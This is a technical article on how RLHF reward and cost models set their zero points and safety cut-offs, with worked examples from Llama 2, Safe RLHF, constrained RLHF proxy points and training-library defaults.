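Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) describes chat models trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid and combines the two with a switch:

combined score = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

combined score = helpfulness score, otherwise

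The tags mark prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. Meta then reverses the sigmoid and standardizes the result, a step it calls whitening. The cut-off of 0.15 corresponds to a score of −1.73 before the sigmoid.

If the safety model had learned only from comparisons, this cut-off would have no fixed meaning. When the prompt has no tag, the earlier responses P and Q, with helpfulness and safety scores of (4, 1) and (2, 2.5), both pass the safety check, so P wins on helpfulness by 4 to 2. If the safety model scored every response to this prompt 3 points lower, P would fail the check with a safety score of −2. That would become its combined score, and Q would win.

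Meta also had safety labels. In 18% of the safety pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. An appendix describes an auxiliary loss that trains the safety model to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. Meta seems to have used this loss in the final model, because the final model's average accuracy on the safety test set, 64.5%, matches that of the version trained with the loss. If the loss works like ordinary training on yes-or-no labels, a score of 0.15 means roughly a 15% chance that the response is safe.

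The auxiliary loss raised the share of unsafe responses that score below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. We can't tell from the first figure whether comparisons alone had put the zero near the boundary between safe and unsafe, because we would also need to know how many safe responses scored below 0.5.

Meta also checked the 0.15 cut-off against labels. On its safety test set, 89% of the responses below the cut-off were unsafe, and the cut-off flagged 55% of all unsafe responses. These figures may not hold for untagged prompts, which are the only ones the cut-off affects, because tagged prompts use the safety score anyway. Unsafe responses should be much rarer for untagged prompts. The percentages for pairs imply that about 44% of the responses in the safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the cut-off flagged about 5% of the safe responses. If the error rates stayed the same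 but only 1% of responses were unsafe, about nine in ten flagged responses would be safe. The error rate on ordinary prompts may be lower, because safe answers to harmless questions are probably easier to recognize.

The helpfulness model's zero matters too, because the switch can give one response its safety score and another response to the same prompt its helpfulness score. In the example where P fails the check, P gets −2 and Q gets 2. If the helpfulness scores for this prompt were 5 points lower, Q would get −3 and rank below P, even though only P failed the check. Safety labels can't prevent this, and neither can whitening, because it comes after the switch and changes both scores in the same way. The problem doesn't arise for tagged prompts, where every response gets its safety score.

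Meta had some reason to trust the absolute levels of both scores. Three annotators rated responses on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' average scores rose with the ratings for both helpfulness and safety. Meta concluded that it could use the scores to judge individual responses, even though it had trained the models on pairs. But an average over many prompts can hide large offsets for individual prompts.

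The effect of the cut-off also depends on the scale of the scores. Meta added a margin to the training loss that requires a larger gap between the two scores in a pair when annotators had a strong preference. The margin pushed scores towards the extremes, and a larger margin pushed them further, so a different margin would change how many responses fall below 0.15. Meta doesn't compare chat models trained with different cut-offs, so the low rate of safety violations in its human evaluation isn't evidence for 0.15 in particular.

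### Labels that define zero cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used safety labels to define the zero itself. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They also ranked the responses to each prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. From the harmlessness data the researchers trained a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses:

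loss = −log σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ · C(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ · C(y₂) )

Here y₁ is the more harmful response of the pair, and s is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the other two fix the zero as pointwise labels do. Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1 and a harmless one has a cost of −1. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the sum of the other two from 0.63 to 2.15, because the harmless response's cost is now on the wrong side of zero.

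Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the cost of an imaginary reference response on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The labels also make σ(−C) an estimate of the probability that a labeler would call the response harmless. A developer could therefore use log σ(−C) as the safety term of an LSC sum without choosing a separate reference value.

The labels determine the zero less precisely when both responses to a prompt have the same label. If both are harmless, lowering their costs together always reduces the loss, so training pushes the costs below zero without determining how far. In the second and third rounds of training, the researchers added a small penalty on the square of each cost, which limits this drift but also shrinks the gaps between costs. The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round and about 85% in the later ones.

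Labels also need a definition that people can apply. The InstructGPT researchers first asked labelers whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a response would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The 14 categories in *Safe RLHF* also make the judgment more concrete, but a different list would move the zero point of the cost scale.

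*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to combining labels with comparisons because, when both responses are harmless, the comparison still forces the model to give one of them a higher cost. In its examples, the original type of cost model scored safe responses as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70, while a classifier trained only on safety labels scored them at 0.05 and 0.35. But the higher cost can still be negative. Costs of −2 and −4 satisfy both the comparison and the labels, so the examples show errors by a trained model, not a contradiction in the loss. Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's score as the cost, and it improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did. Safety labels may do little to teach a classifier to distinguish between two clearly harmful responses, whereas comparisons supply that information.

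### From the zero to the weight

Ideally, Dai and colleagues would have required every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost over all prompts instead. The language model maximizes R − λC, where R is the helpfulness score, and the weight λ changes during training:

new log λ = old log λ + α · λ · ( average cost − threshold )

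The step size α determines how fast the weight λ changes. λ rises, giving safety more weight, when the average cost is above the threshold, and falls when it is below. At any one moment the rule is a weighted sum, so the offsets for individual prompts cancel from the language model's update, and the zero affects training through λ. With λ = 1, α = 0.04 and an average cost of −1, a threshold of 0 lowers λ by about 4%, and a threshold of −3 raises it by about 8%. Adding a constant to every cost has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount, so only the average offset over the training prompts matters.

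A limit on the average allows some very harmful responses if the others are safe enough. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies a threshold of 0. The researchers used that threshold in the first round and −3 in the next two. A response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of a harmful label, so the stricter threshold leaves more room for error. But a threshold of −3 still allows the response with a cost of 10 if the other nine each have a cost of −5.

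Over three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The later rounds also used new prompts from people trying to elicit harmful answers, new preference data and several different training settings, so the paper can't show how much changing the threshold contributed.

The closest thing to a controlled test compares the adaptive method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, though none of the runs isolates the effect of the zero. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive method. In theory, some fixed weight should produce the same optimum as the constraint, so the advantage must come from finding a good weight or from changing it during training. Part of it may also come from the KL penalty. The adaptive method divides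 the combined reward by 1 + λ, which the paper's fixed-weight formula does not do. At λ = 10, this makes the penalty 5.5 times as strong relative to the reward as it would be otherwise.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) also trains its cost model on safety labels and uses the same boundary, defining a response as safe if its cost is at most zero. A model can no longer meet the standard by being safe on average, so each prompt's own offset matters.

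*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also sets its threshold for harm at zero, but trains the cost model with the Bradley–Terry loss and omits the additional terms from *Safe RLHF*. The omitted terms appear to include the label terms, without which nothing in the loss determines where zero lies. The method is supposed to ensure with high probability that a language model meets its safety constraint. But if a second training run produced a cost model that assigned every response a cost 1 point higher, the same language model could fail the test with no change in its behavior.

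### The score beyond which more reward stops helping

A developer can also look for a reference value by observing training. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the score at which further increases begin to reduce real quality a "proxy point". They studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, predicting the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the model's line matched the real one in wording and meaning, and the other measured whether both lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgment, they used an average of other automatic measures of quality and diversity.

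The researchers first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. Each time, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. They then fitted a surface to the results to estimate the best combination of the two rewards, which differed from the two peaks they had found separately. The best value for one reward therefore depends on which other rewards the developer includes. A boundary based on safety labels doesn't depend on the other rewards, because labelers judge the response without knowing what those rewards are.

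The final step uses the proxy points as constraints. One version keeps the language model as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each average reward to at least reach its proxy point. A reward can still exceed its proxy point if training on the other reward raises it. Another version requires each average reward to equal its proxy point, so training can also push a reward back down.

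The proxy point comes from the reward model's scores, so it shifts when they do. But finding it requires a trusted evaluation and, in the method's basic form, several training runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a version that uses less compute by adjusting the proxy points during a single run.

Neither reward in this study came from a reward model trained on comparisons, so neither had an arbitrary offset. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a reward model based on a language model. The paper repeated the search several times, with another reward model as the standard of quality, and used the most conservative of the resulting proxy points. This suggests that the estimates varied between runs. The paper optimized only one reward, so it did not test how proxy points affect a compromise between objectives.

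The table shows what each recipe needs besides the comparisons or automatic scores that supply the reward.

| Recipe | What the reference value marks | Additional data |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Average human summary | Human-written summaries |
| InstructGPT | Average human demonstration | Human-written demonstrations |
| *Llama 2* | Low estimated chance of being safe | Safety labels for training and for testing the cut-off |
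| Dai and colleagues | Boundary between safe and harmful | A safety label for every response |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Score at which quality begins to fall | A trusted evaluation, repeated during training |

### Library defaults and pass marks

Many developers train reward models with open software libraries, whose default settings can determine the zero without anyone choosing it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from April 2025 describes an option that adds the centering penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues to the usual loss. The option is off by default, and the documentation's example sets its coefficient to 0.01. EasyDeL's *reward config*, from another library, turns the same option on by default with a coefficient of 0.1. Two developers with the same data could therefore get different zeros just because they used different software.

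Even with the penalty on, zero marks the middle of the training pairs, and a response that scores zero may not be acceptable. The defaults also don't show how many developers change them.

Rubrics with a stated pass mark provide a clearer zero. In Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2, raters used a five-point safety scale on which 1 and 2 meant a violation and 3 or more meant no violation. Dai and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to score harmlessness from 0 to 10, with responses that meet the safety criteria above 5 and unsafe ones below 5. They also put the dividing line for helpfulness at 5. Subtracting 5 from each score would give both objectives a zero with a stated meaning that stays the same across prompts.

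Both projects used these scales only to evaluate finished models. Before training on such scores, a developer would need to check that the judge applies the pass mark consistently, for example by comparing its scores with human safety labels for different kinds of prompts. Above the pass mark, the scales measure how helpful a safe response is. On Meta's scale, a 3 means a safe but unhelpful response and a 5 means a safe and very helpful one. Under the instructions for GPT-4, a safe response likewise scores higher if it gives more helpful information. Adding such a safety score to a separate helpfulness score would therefore count helpfulness twice for safe responses. Capping the safety score at the pass mark would avoid this.

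OpenAI's two recipes date from 2020 and 2022 and Meta's from 2023. They don't cover the models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta offer today, so they don't show whether those companies center their reward scores or what their safety cut-offs mean. Alibaba has published more recent details for its Quark medical model, whose training normalizes each reward with a mean and standard deviation fixed beforehand.
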